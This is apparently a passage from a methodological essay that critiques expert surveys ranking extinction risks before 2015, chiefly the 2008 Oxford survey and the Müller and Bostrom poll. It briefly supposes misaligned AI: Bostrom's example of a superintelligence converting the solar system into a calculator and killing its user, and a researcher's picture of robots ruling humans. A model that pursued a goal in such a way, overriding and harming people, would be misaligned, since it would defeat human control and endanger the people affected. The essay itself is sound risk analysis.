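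The survey's 4% figure for war covers all the wars respondents expected, so it overstates how deadly they thought a single war would be. A 98% chance of at least one event corresponds to an average of about four events, so the 4% works out to about 1% per war. That is roughly three times the power-law result, a small difference for guesses of this kind. The corresponding calculation for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons gives about 0.14%, close to the survey's 0.2% for nuclear terrorism.

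The survey's ratio for AI is 50%, more than a hundred times the 0.3% for war. The respondents could still be right, since a machine that pursues a goal against human resistance may not behave like a war. But they had no past AI disasters to extrapolate from, so the 50% can only have come from arguments about what such a machine would do.

### A ratio of medians is nobody's answer

Each of these percentages is one median divided by another, and the result can be very different from what a typical respondent believed. Finding the true figure would require dividing each person's extinction estimate by their estimate for a million deaths, then taking the median of those ratios. Two imaginary groups of three people show how much the two methods' results can differ.

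| | Million dead | Extinction | Person's own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first person | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Group A, second person | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Group A, third person | 40% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Group B, first person | 6% | 6% | 100% |
| Group B, second person | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Group B, third person | 50% | 5% | 10% |

Both groups have a median of 10% for a million deaths and 5% for extinction, the same as the Oxford respondents' medians for AI. Dividing the extinction median by the median for a million deaths gives 50% for each group. But if we divide each respondent's own two estimates instead, the median ratio is 100% in group A and 10% in group B. Most of group B think an AI disaster would usually leave survivors, which we couldn't have learned from the published medians.

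We can prove something weaker about the Oxford respondents, because AI has the same median, 5%, for a billion deaths and for extinction. Suppose 13 people answered both questions, and nobody gave extinction a higher chance than a billion deaths. At least seven of them put extinction at 5% or more, and at least seven put a billion deaths at 5% or less. With only 13 people, at least one must be in both groups, and that person must have answered 5% to both questions. That person therefore thought that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Most of the respondents may well have thought so, but we can be sure of only one.

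Each of Sandberg and Bostrom's dot plots shows how widely the answers to one question varied, but they gave no figures for the spread. Counting the dots would not give each person's ratios, because the plots don't show which dots belong to the same person.

### Comparing the parts with the whole

The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%, slightly less than the 19% that respondents gave for the overall risk. Simple addition is not quite right, though, because it counts a future twice if two of the disasters would each have ended the species. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all eight is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

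0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.836

The chance of extinction is then about 16.4%. The estimate for all wars already includes nuclear wars, so the 0.99 for nuclear wars should be removed, which lowers the total to 15.6%.

One possible explanation for the gap between 15.6% and 19% is that the form left out many dangers, which respondents could count in their overall figure. These unlisted risks would need a combined chance of about 4% to close the gap, as much as the median for all wars. That chance would have to be higher if respondents had counted the same deaths under several headings. In the extreme case, every war that caused extinction would be fought with nanotechnology, engineered germs or AI, so the line for all wars would add nothing to the others. The listed risks would then combine to 12.1%, and the unlisted ones would need a combined chance of about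 8%.

Or there may be no gap to explain, because medians don't have to add up even when every person's answers do. Suppose three people are asked about AI, war and pandemics. Each gives a different danger a 10% chance of causing extinction and gives the other two 1% each. Each person's total is 12%, if we ignore the small overlap, but the median for every danger is 1%, so the medians add up to only 3%. Medians can also add up to more than the total. If each person gave 5% to two of the dangers and nothing to the third, with a different danger left out each time, every median would be 5%. The medians would add up to 15%, although everyone's total was 10%.

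The speakers at Oxford specialised in very different dangers, so each could plausibly have rated a different one as most likely. That pattern would make the overall median higher than the sum of the medians for the individual dangers. The published figures don't show whether it accounts for three points of the 19%, all of it, or none.

Beard and colleagues make the same point about multiplication. Multiplying a group's median for the chance that anyone builds superintelligence by its median for the chance that it would then cause extinction can give a substantially different result from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence. Suppose three people put the first chance at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the second at 5%, 80% and 10%, respectively. Multiplying the medians gives 5%, but the three people's own products are 0.5%, 40% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

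### Unpacking bias

Sandberg and Bostrom warned that unpacking bias probably affected their results, but they did not say in which direction. Unpacking bias is the tendency to judge an event more likely when a question lists the ways it could happen. For example, a passenger may say a train has a 20% chance of being late, but say 30% when asked about the chance of it being late because of a signal fault, a missing driver, bad weather or anything else, although both questions cover every possible delay.

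*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by proposing that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself, so they can assign a higher probability to a more detailed description. Tversky and Koehler found that when there are only two possibilities, such as extinction and survival, people's estimates add up to 100%, but when there are more, the estimates for the separate possibilities tend to add up to more than the estimate for all of them together. The effect is stronger when people estimate probabilities, as they did at Oxford, than when they estimate frequencies. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky) describes the same pattern.

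Expertise does not seem to offer much protection against the effects of wording. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians brief clinical cases to see whether the wording of a possibility changed their estimates. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) report in *The Unlikelihood Effect* that people in this study thought a patient was more likely to survive when they saw a list of the ways the patient could survive.

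Unpacking bias alone would have made the eight separate estimates in 2008 add up to more than the overall estimate, but they added up to less. That is weak evidence against the bias, for the reasons above and because the form may have raised the overall estimate too. Respondents considered nanotechnology, AI, war and disease one at a time before giving an overall figure, so they had already unpacked extinction. They might have answered 10% if the only question had been how likely humanity was to die out before 2100. Unpacking is therefore a reason to think 19% is too high, even though the separate estimates add up to less than that.

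This does not mean AI ranked too high, because AI had a single line while nanotechnology, pandemics and nuclear danger had two each. Given the bias, separate lines for AI misuse, accidents and loss of control would be expected to draw estimates totalling more than 5%. The two nanotechnology lines add up to 5.5%, which would break the tie and put nanotechnology as a whole ahead of AI, but splitting the risk into two lines could easily account for the extra half point.

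Karmarkar and Kupor mention earlier work in which unpacking a category into just a few examples lowered its estimated probability instead of raising it, apparently because people then overlooked the rest. Their own experiments found another way that unpacking can lower an estimate. In the first, 390 people recruited online read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from flea bites. One group read that a single kind of flea caused it, and another read that seven kinds did. A third group read about the seven kinds and also saw the chance of infection from each, such as 8%, which added up to 58%. All three groups then rated how likely infection was, from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". The third group rated it less likely than the others did, though all had read the same total. Karmarkar and Kupor think that people who see a series of small numbers dwell on how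 unlikely each cause is, and combine the numbers in a way closer to averaging than to adding.

An Oxford respondent who had just written 5%, 5%, 4% and 2% may have reacted similarly and given a lower overall figure. But the researchers in the experiment supplied the percentages, whereas the Oxford respondents chose their own, so the effect may not apply to the survey. The two biases push the 19% in opposite directions, and the survey doesn't show which was stronger.

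### What the blanks could hide

Leaving out blanks that meant zero, a problem that Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged, can change a median a great deal. Suppose 100 people fill in the form and 20 of them leave the AI line blank. The published median is the middle of the 80 answers, halfway between the 40th and the 41st from the bottom. If all 20 blanks meant zero, there are really 100 answers, and the lowest 20 are zeros. The middle of the 100 is the 50th, which is the 30th of the 80 answers that people wrote down. (Strictly, it lies between the 30th and the 31st.)

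The 20 people might instead have been more worried than anyone else and unable to settle on a number, in which case the true median would be the 50th of the 80 answers. Statisticians call it partial identification when they make no assumption about the missing answers and report the full range of results that the data allow. Charles Manski proposed this approach in 1989, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) gives the general formula. If a fraction *p* of people answered, the lowest possible median is the answer 1 − 0.5/*p* of the way up the list, and the highest is the answer 0.5/*p* of the way up. With *p* = 0.8 these are 37.5% and 62.5%, or the 30th and 50th answers out of 80. If half or more of the people leave the line blank, the lowest possible median is zero.

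The same reasoning applies to shares. If half of those who answered gave AI at least 5%, and a fifth of all respondents left the line blank, the share of all respondents who would have given at least 5% could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, the width of this range equals the proportion of missing answers. Inviting more people to the conference would have narrowed the range only if a smaller proportion had left the line blank.

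A few blank answers could have broken the tie for first place. Suppose 13 people returned the form and all of them answered the question about extinction by nanotechnology weapons, but three left the one about AI blank. The other ten wrote 0.1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%, which gives the median of 5% in the table. If the three people meant zero, the median of all 13 would be the fourth written answer, 3%, and AI would fall to third place, behind nanotechnology weapons at 5% and all wars at 4%. If they had estimates of 10% or more in mind, the median would be the seventh written answer, 10%, and AI would be first on its own. AI would also have been first on its own if the three people had instead left the nanotechnology question blank and meant zero.

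An average would have been even more sensitive to the three missing answers. The ten written answers average 10.6%, but the average of all thirteen would be about 8% if the missing answers were all 0% and about 31% if they were all 100%.

The blanks matter much less if many people chose the same number. Suppose the ten answers had been 0.1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. The fourth through seventh are all 5%, so three blanks could not have moved the median, whatever they meant. People often answer such questions with round numbers, and 5% is a popular choice. But some medians in the table, such as 0.03% and 19%, are unlikely answers for one person to give. Each may be the midpoint between two answers, such as 0.01% and 0.05%, because the median of an even number of answers is the midpoint of the middle two. If 13 people returned the form, an even number of replies to a question would mean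 that at least one of them had left it blank.

Respondents probably left blanks to mean zero more often for some risks than for others. An astronomer who thought superintelligent machines were science fiction might have skipped that line, but would be unlikely to have skipped the question of whether wars would kill a million people by 2100. This would make the published medians for AI and nanotechnology too high compared with the one for war. In the extinction column, however, respondents might also have left war blank if they thought some people would survive even the worst war.

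Missing answers can also make a table inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. The paper *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* points out that people may be unable or unwilling to give a forecast for every event, which causes problems for simple averaging. In the Oxford survey, the medians for AI and war may come from slightly different sets of people. If sceptics answered one question and skipped the other, the ranking compares estimates from two different groups.

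## Other rankings of extinction risks made before 2015

The Oxford ranking is based on few answers, so it would be more credible if other people had reached it independently. The closest match before 2015 is a list that one of the survey's own authors published six years before the survey.

### Bostrom's list of 2002

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, divided existential catastrophes into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by someone's choice. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what it could have, and in a "whimper" it gradually loses nearly everything worth valuing. Bangs come closest to human extinction as the 2008 form used the term, and he numbered eleven of them:

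1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters
9. naturally occurring disease
10. asteroid or comet impact
11. runaway global warming

In his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", Nick Bostrom ranked risks roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. He meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. He gave no percentages for the individual risks, so the ranking doesn't show whether he thought badly programmed superintelligence was half as likely as nanotechnology misuse or a hundredth as likely.

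Nick Bostrom worried about nanotechnology because attack looked much easier than defence. Someone could release self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that ate or poisoned the biosphere. Governments would struggle to prevent this because building the robots would take no rare isotopes or conspicuous factories. He thought nobody could be sure that humanity would survive an all-out nuclear war, though he did not claim it would kill everyone. He also feared that people would make a mistake in setting a superintelligence's goals. In his example, they ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

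Six of the eight risks on the 2008 form have a counterpart on this list. Five of them are in the same order on both: nanotechnology weapons, superintelligent AI (tied with nanotechnology weapons in 2008), engineered pandemics, nanotechnology accidents and natural pandemics. The sixth, nuclear war, fell from second of the six in 2002 to fourth in 2008.

The two rankings were not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Bostrom worked on both, and in the 2002 paper he thanked three of the conference's speakers (Cirkovic, Hanson and Treder) for their comments. He had also presented an early version of the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, where the audience presumably already thought nanotechnology was important. The Oxford respondents disagreed with him about nuclear war, however, perhaps because the nuclear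 specialists at the conference had accepted that it could not cause extinction.

Fourth place among the bangs also understates how much AI worried him, because AI appears again among the shrieks. There he put a flawed superintelligence second, behind a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer and improves itself until nobody can compete with it. Third was a repressive world government, which he thought a small group might set up by controlling the first superintelligence. Some people might survive all of these, so none belongs in a ranking of extinction risks. On a strict reading of his criterion for bangs, a superintelligence that killed everyone and carried on would not count, because it would itself be intelligent life from Earth. He evidently didn't intend that reading, since he listed superintelligence among the bangs.

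He also did not treat a high place on the list as a reason to delay a technology. He wanted superintelligence early because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

For the overall risk, Bostrom wrote that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion. He relied partly on indirect arguments, such as the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, which Sandberg also raised in 2008, and did not add up estimates for the separate risks. The figure covers all four groups and has no deadline, although the paper's next paragraph discusses a period of a couple of centuries or less. The Oxford median of 19% was for extinction alone, before 2100, so the two figures are compatible.

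### The workshop on 21 July 2008

Twenty-eight people attended the policy workshop on the day after the conference closed. One aim was to identify the biggest threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's report *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). More than half of the participants had spoken at the conference, including Yudkowsky, Treder and Phoenix. The newcomers included a director of an investment firm and two British officials, one working on adaptation to climate change and the other on civil emergencies.

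Tickell and his colleagues did not produce a ranking. Their first recommendation in the record of the day was to study the most severe catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years, but they did not say which those are. The recommendations mention enriched uranium, biological weapons, climate change, and water and food supply. AI and advanced nanotechnology each came up once, when Bostrom listed the subjects of the new book in his opening talk. He then turned to biological and nuclear dangers and to stockpiles of food. The discussion that followed included the extinction of other species, flooding in Bangladesh and the causes of financial crises.

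The workshop, whose participants overlapped heavily with the conference's, therefore gave no attention to the two risks at the top of the conference's survey. This isn't strong evidence against the survey, because the workshop's participants were looking for things the British government could do soon, and the officials worked with short deadlines. John Tesh of the Cabinet Office described a forthcoming National Risk Register, for which about 100 people around the government had agreed on the main risks of the next five years. Superintelligent AI would hardly have belonged on a list covering that period. One participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not arrive for 15 years or more but needed immediate preparation. Tesh replied that his office was not confined to short-term risks.

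The participants also advised governments on how to estimate such risks. They recommended prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the others' answers. They wanted assessors to check whether institutional agendas or errors of judgement had skewed the results. As far as their report shows, Sandberg and Bostrom used none of these methods in the survey they ran that week.

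### Votes by readers of LessWrong

Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion site mainly about clear reasoning and also about the future of AI. In a long questionnaire about themselves and their opinions, its readers chose the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The table shows the percentage who chose each disaster.

| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
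| Engineered pandemic | 17.8 | 23.0 | 20.6 |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Nuclear war | 13.9 | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Asteroid | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Number of respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,503 |

The site's *2011 Survey Results* list environmental collapse at 12.3%, but 145 votes out of 1,090 is 13.3%. The columns add up to less than 100% because some people skipped the question or gave another answer.

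These respondents were not experts on the risks. In 2011 their average age was 27 and 43% were students. About a third were computer scientists, but only 43 people said they were involved in AI, and only five worked in medicine. Their answers are a useful contrast with the Oxford survey because the group was much larger and many of its members had encountered the same arguments about AI.

Engineered pandemics ranked first each time. AI ranked second in 2011, third in 2012 and second again in 2014, when its share was almost the same as in 2011. Some of the movement probably reflects who took part, since more of the 2012 respondents said they were new to the survey than said they had taken one before. The readers' median estimate of the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without such a catastrophe was 80% in all three years.

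The biggest difference from the Oxford survey is in nanotechnology, which tied for first place there and came last or next to last here. The order of AI and engineered pandemics is easier to reconcile. A disaster that killed 90% of the seven billion people alive in 2011 would cause about 6.3 billion deaths, which falls between two of the Oxford survey's categories, a billion deaths and extinction. The Oxford respondents ranked engineered pandemics above AI for a billion deaths and below it for extinction.

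"Unfriendly AI" was the site's name for an AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. The term was narrower than the Oxford survey's single item for AI, and readers who most feared people misusing AI had no obvious option to choose.

### Which readers chose AI

In the comments under the 2011 results, one reader tested whether people more attached to the site answered differently. The reader combined the points other users had awarded each person, how many of Yudkowsky's main essays they had read, and how long they had been around into a single score. Among the 822 people with usable answers, those with higher scores were more likely to choose unfriendly AI and thought a catastrophe before 2100 more likely. Both differences were statistically significant, but the reader did not report their size.

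This could mean that the essays persuaded people, or that people who already worried about AI read more of them and stayed longer. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two, and the same doubt applies to the conference in Oxford. But in 2011, 420 respondents said they had read about three quarters or more of the essays, and only 180 people in the whole survey voted for AI, so more than half of the site's most committed readers must have chosen something else or left the question blank.

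### Why votes and probabilities can disagree

The 16.5% is the share of people who thought AI the most likely of eight disasters, not the probability of an AI disaster. A reader who voted for AI and put the chance of any such catastrophe at 20%, the median, must have given AI at least 2.5%, an eighth of the total, provided that the eight options covered everything the reader had in mind. That reader could also have given AI close to 20%. Someone who thought every disaster on the list extremely unlikely could still vote for the least unlikely one, and that vote would count as much as the vote of someone who expected AI to kill nearly everybody.

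Votes and medians can rank risks in opposite orders even when they come from the same beliefs, because a vote records only each person's first choice, while a median depends on everyone's estimate of each risk. Suppose 100 people hold the following views.

| People | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | They vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 3% | 2% | AI |
| 35 | 1% | 5% | 3% | Engineered pandemic |
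| 25 | 1% | 4% | 5% | Nuclear war |
| Median of all 100 | 1% | 4% | 3% | |

AI gets the most votes, 40, ahead of engineered pandemics with 35 and nuclear war with 25. It ranks last by median, because 60 of the 100 people gave it 1%. In this case, ranking by average would put AI first, like the vote, at 8.6%.

A risk can also have the highest median without getting any votes. Suppose one person fears AI most, another an engineered pandemic and a third nuclear war. Each gives their most feared disaster 10%, the other two 1% and nanotechnology 5%. Nobody votes for nanotechnology, but its median is 5%, while the median for each of the others is 1%. This may partly explain why nanotechnology ranked so high at Oxford and so low on LessWrong. The talk on nanotechnology at Oxford may also have raised its ranking there, if the respondents had heard it by then.

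Splitting a subject into several options also affects votes, but here we can correct for that by adding the votes together. Anyone who thought an engineered pandemic was the most likely disaster must have thought a pandemic of some kind was at least as likely. A single option for pandemics would therefore have won at least the combined votes for engineered and natural pandemics, which were 26% in 2011, 31% in 2012 and 28% in 2014. AI never got more than 17%. The Oxford medians can't be added in this way.

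## Surveys before 2015 that asked about AI alone

LessWrong's voters chose from eight disasters, but other surveys from before 2015 asked almost entirely about AI. Those surveys therefore can't show how AI ranks against war or disease, although writers often cite them alongside the 2008 results.

Five of these surveys covered harm as well as when human-level AI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom ran the largest in 2012–13 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The others are a poll that Donald Michie published in 1973, a questionnaire at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can handle intellectual tasks in general), a poll at an Oxford conference in January 2011, and a series of emails from Alexander Kruel, a member of LessWrong.

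| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Harm in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 poll | up to 67 | unknown | "takeover" of human affairs |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | unknown | strongly negative outcome for humanity |
| Oxford, 2011 | 35 | about 41% | "extremely bad/existential catastrophe" |
| Kruel, 2011–13 | 37 | unknown | human extinction |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |

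### "Negligible" or "substantial"

Michie, a well-known AI researcher, described in a few lines a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, says on its *Michie Survey* page that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of the people who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not report how many of the 67 skipped the question. A takeover would not necessarily kill anyone, and the answers can't be converted into percentages, because one person might call a 5% risk substantial and another might call it negligible.

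Müller and Bostrom took the poll's results on timing from Michie's graph. They report that 1% of respondents expected human-level machines in 10 years, 17% in 20 years, 19% in 50 years and 25% in more than 50 years. These figures add up to only 62%, so they are probably numbers of people rather than percentages, with 62 of the 67 respondents giving a date. If so, 44 of the 62 expected to wait 50 years or longer. Some who called the risk negligible may have meant that it was too far off to worry about, although the word "ultimate" implied no deadline.

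### Does it matter who builds it?

Seth Baum, who criticised the 2008 book for leaving out expert elicitation, ran one in March 2009 with Ben and Ted Goertzel. They adapted their form from one that other researchers had used to ask experts how airborne particles affect the climate (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011, *How long until human-level AI?*). They gave it to 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent AI organisations. All but four said they were doing AI research.

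The form covered three cases, in which the first machine to pass the Turing test (that is, to pass for a human in conversation) is built by an open-source project, the United States military or a company seeking profit. For each case, participants estimated the chance of a strongly negative outcome for humanity.

In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote that the experts' answers "diverged wildly". Four people put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the machine. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The other 17 thought the builder mattered but disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the machine itself, and others about misuse by the people who controlled it.

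These respondents had thought hard about AGI, which is a reason to listen to them, but they had also chosen to work on it. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that they were probably highly selected for optimism about how soon human-level AI would come. Selection may have lowered their estimates of harm, since few people would spend a career building something they expected to be a disaster. It may also have raised them, since people who think AGI is impossible would not worry about it and would not attend the conference.

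A typing error in the survey led some participants to answer a question about research funding of $1 billion a year when the organisers had meant $100 billion. Some participants asked which version of the Turing test to assume, and the organisers told them an hour's conversation rather than five minutes, because a simple chatbot might pass the shorter test. Nobody knows how many people at the conference declined to take part, and participants were not anonymous.

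### What AI researchers told Alexander Kruel

Kruel wrote to researchers between 2011 and 2013 and published their replies under their names. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 people, 27 of whom gave forecasts of human-level AI that were detailed enough to use. It classifies those 27 as 10 AGI researchers, 13 other AI researchers, one futurist and three others. The number of researchers who did not reply is unknown.

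Kruel's question, like the one in 2008, was about human extinction, but it was conditional. In the last version, reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), he asked, if someone created an AI that could modify itself and that nobody could prove to be safe, how likely it was to cause human extinction within 100 years. Earlier versions had no deadline and referred to "badly done AI". Kruel says in *Interview series on risks from AI* that he twice asked LessWrong's readers to improve his questions and changed them both times, so the 37 respondents did not all answer the same questions. Some respondents also rewrote the questions. Nils Nilsson, a retired Stanford professor, changed the one about human-level intelligence to ask when AI could do around 80% of jobs as well as people, according to a reader's comment under Kruel's *QA with experts on risks from AI 2*.

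AI Impacts judged that most respondents found extinction by AI implausible. Pat Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea ludicrous. Tim Finin put it at .001, Brandon Rohrer below 1%, and Peter Gacs near 1%. Paul Cohen answered "near zero" and thought people were more likely to wreck their universities and then fight over the remaining water and land.

Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance and would avoid extinction only if their robot masters decided to keep some of them. J. Storrs Hall could imagine one way humans might go extinct, which was if one military built an AI into a doomsday device and another military called its bluff.

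Some respondents objected to the question. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, saw little point in assigning a probability to the event. In Kruel's *QA with experts on risks from AI 3*, he also criticized the condition that nobody could prove the AI safe, asking what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. Hall compared the demand to requiring proof from a baby's DNA that it would never sin.

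A researcher who puts extinction at 1% given dangerous AI cannot put the overall chance much above 1%, even if he is certain that someone will build it. That is a fifth of the 2008 median or less, so the numerical answers from Kruel's researchers are the clearest sign from this period that the Oxford respondents were more worried than many people in the field. The evidence is still weak, because Kruel published the replies with names attached, and some professors might have avoided an answer like 10% to protect their reputations. The researchers who had thought longest about the question may also have been the ones who refused to give a number.

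Kruel did compare AI with other dangers in one early question, asking whether the risks from AI outweigh other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology. William Uther, who answered that version, wrote elsewhere in his reply that developments in the biological sciences worried him much more. Kruel put the same question to LessWrong's readers in a post called *Survey*, and they split between yes, no and don't know. One reader wanted nearly every question defined before answering. Another thought nuclear war and engineered epidemics were clearly worse than AI, and a third ranked AI first because so few other disasters could end civilisation. These answers came from a handful of volunteers in a comment thread, so they are no better evidence than the site's own votes, which over a thousand people cast.

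### Both extremes at once

Sandberg and Bostrom, who had run the 2008 survey, held another informal poll on 16 January 2011 at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) report 35 responses and estimate a response rate of about 41%. Sixteen respondents worked in AI, robotics, computer science or engineering, six worked in philosophy, and the others came from a wide range of fields. On average, respondents said they had already given the subject nearly sustained study.

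Respondents considered a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, and divided their probability among five kinds of ultimate consequence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Sandberg and Bostrom found more weight on the two extremes than in between. Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the pattern did not simply come from a split between optimists and pessimists.

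Averaging such answers on a scale from good to bad would hide the only part of people's views that bears on extinction. Suppose one person gives 45% to each extreme and 10% to a neutral outcome, and another gives 100% to neutral. Both have the same average, but the first thinks existential catastrophe almost as likely as not and the second thinks it impossible.

Sandberg and Bostrom plotted these answers but did not give an average for each outcome, so there is no 2011 figure to compare with 5%. They found no significant difference between the philosophers, the AI researchers and the others, though groups of six or eight people could reveal only a very large one. They advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt", partly because some people had come to the conference in groups and probably shared opinions.

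### How 170 answers became 18%

Müller and Bostrom wanted a wider sample, so they emailed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013 and asked the same kind of question about HLMI, a machine that can do most human jobs. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run". The mean for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" was 18%.

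| Group | Answered | Response rate | Link with the organisers | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | They organised one and hosted the other | 24% |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | Müller organised it | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | Probably none for most | 8% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | Probably none for most | 6% |
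| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | | 18% |

Groups with higher response rates also gave higher mean estimates. Müller and Bostrom think the response rates differed because people who had attended a conference that one of them organised knew who was writing to them. Attendance could also partly explain the estimates, if people who share the organisers' worries are more willing to attend their events and return their forms. But the groups also differed in occupation. Most of the Thessaloniki participants were theorists, and many of them doubted large claims about AI, yet their mean was more than double that of the most-cited authors. Four groups are too few to separate these explanations.

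The two conference groups received 36% of the invitations and gave 68% of the answers, so the 18% mean mostly reflects their views. If each group's nonrespondents had answered as its respondents did, the mean would have been about 12%. The mean for the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors alone is about 7%. The total of 170 slightly overstates the number of respondents, because Müller and Bostrom counted people twice if they belonged to two groups.

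Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Over a decade later, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in a much larger survey for a similar reason, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 2013 invitation probably discouraged sceptics further, since it named Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, as where the results would appear. Some sceptics still replied. Stephen Muggleton commented that books and films were largely driving the fear of AI, and his comment is now on PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*.

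To test for this bias, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from Thessaloniki and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three responded. The dates they expected for HLMI gave no sign that non-respondents expected it later than the earlier respondents did. Müller and Bostrom reported no such comparison for the question about harm. The check is therefore no evidence that the 18% is free of the same bias, and three responses would have been too few to settle the question anyway.

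Müller and Bostrom summarize their survey as showing that experts see about a one in three chance (31%) of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure includes 13% for "on balance bad", which could mean a world with high unemployment and no deaths. Respondents gave 52% to the two good outcomes, and the most-cited authors gave them 60%.

### From an overall chance to a conditional one

The 2008 median of 5% allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligent AI before 2100, whereas Müller and Bostrom's respondents assumed that the machine would exist. To put the 2008 figure on the same footing, we divide it by the chance of arrival:

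chance of extinction given AI = overall chance of extinction by AI ÷ chance that AI arrives

| Chance that superintelligent AI arrives before 2100 | Extinction given arrival, if the overall chance is 5% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 75% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 28% | 18% |

The 2008 survey did not include a question about the chance of arrival, so that estimate has to come from other surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date by which HLMI was 90% likely was 2075, excluding the 28 people (16.5% of the total) who answered "never" for that level of confidence. In the 2011 poll, the median dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance, which would put the chance by 2100 between 50% and 90%.

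Superintelligence would be more capable than the machine defined in either survey. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median chance of 75% that a machine far better than any human at most professions would follow within 30 years of HLMI. Multiplying 90% by 75% gives a chance of about 68% that superintelligence arrives, and dividing 5% by this gives 7.4%. The result is rough because it multiplies medians, but it is within the range of 5.6% to 10%.

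The converted figure happens to be close to the 6% and 8% from the two groups of technical researchers. It would reach 18% only if the Oxford respondents had put the chance of arrival at about 28%, much lower than the 2011 and 2012–13 surveys suggest. These comparisons could suggest, but do not establish, that the Oxford respondents agreed with ordinary AI researchers and that the 2012 conference attendees were more alarmed.

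### Why 5% and 18% still do not compare

Even after the conversion, the two surveys measure different things:

- **Median against mean.** The 5% is a median and the 18% is an average. Müller and Bostrom published both for another question, the chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of HLMI. The median was 10% and the mean 19%. If the answers about catastrophe were as lopsided, their median would have been around 9 or 10%.
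- **Extinction against existential catastrophe.** Müller and Bostrom's respondents could also count a future in which people survived under a machine's permanent control.
- **A deadline against none.** The 2008 form stopped at 2100, while "in the long run" has no end. A footnote to *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggests that the 2008 respondents may have thought extinction by 2100 made up less than a quarter of the total existential risk from AI, since a catastrophe could also come later.
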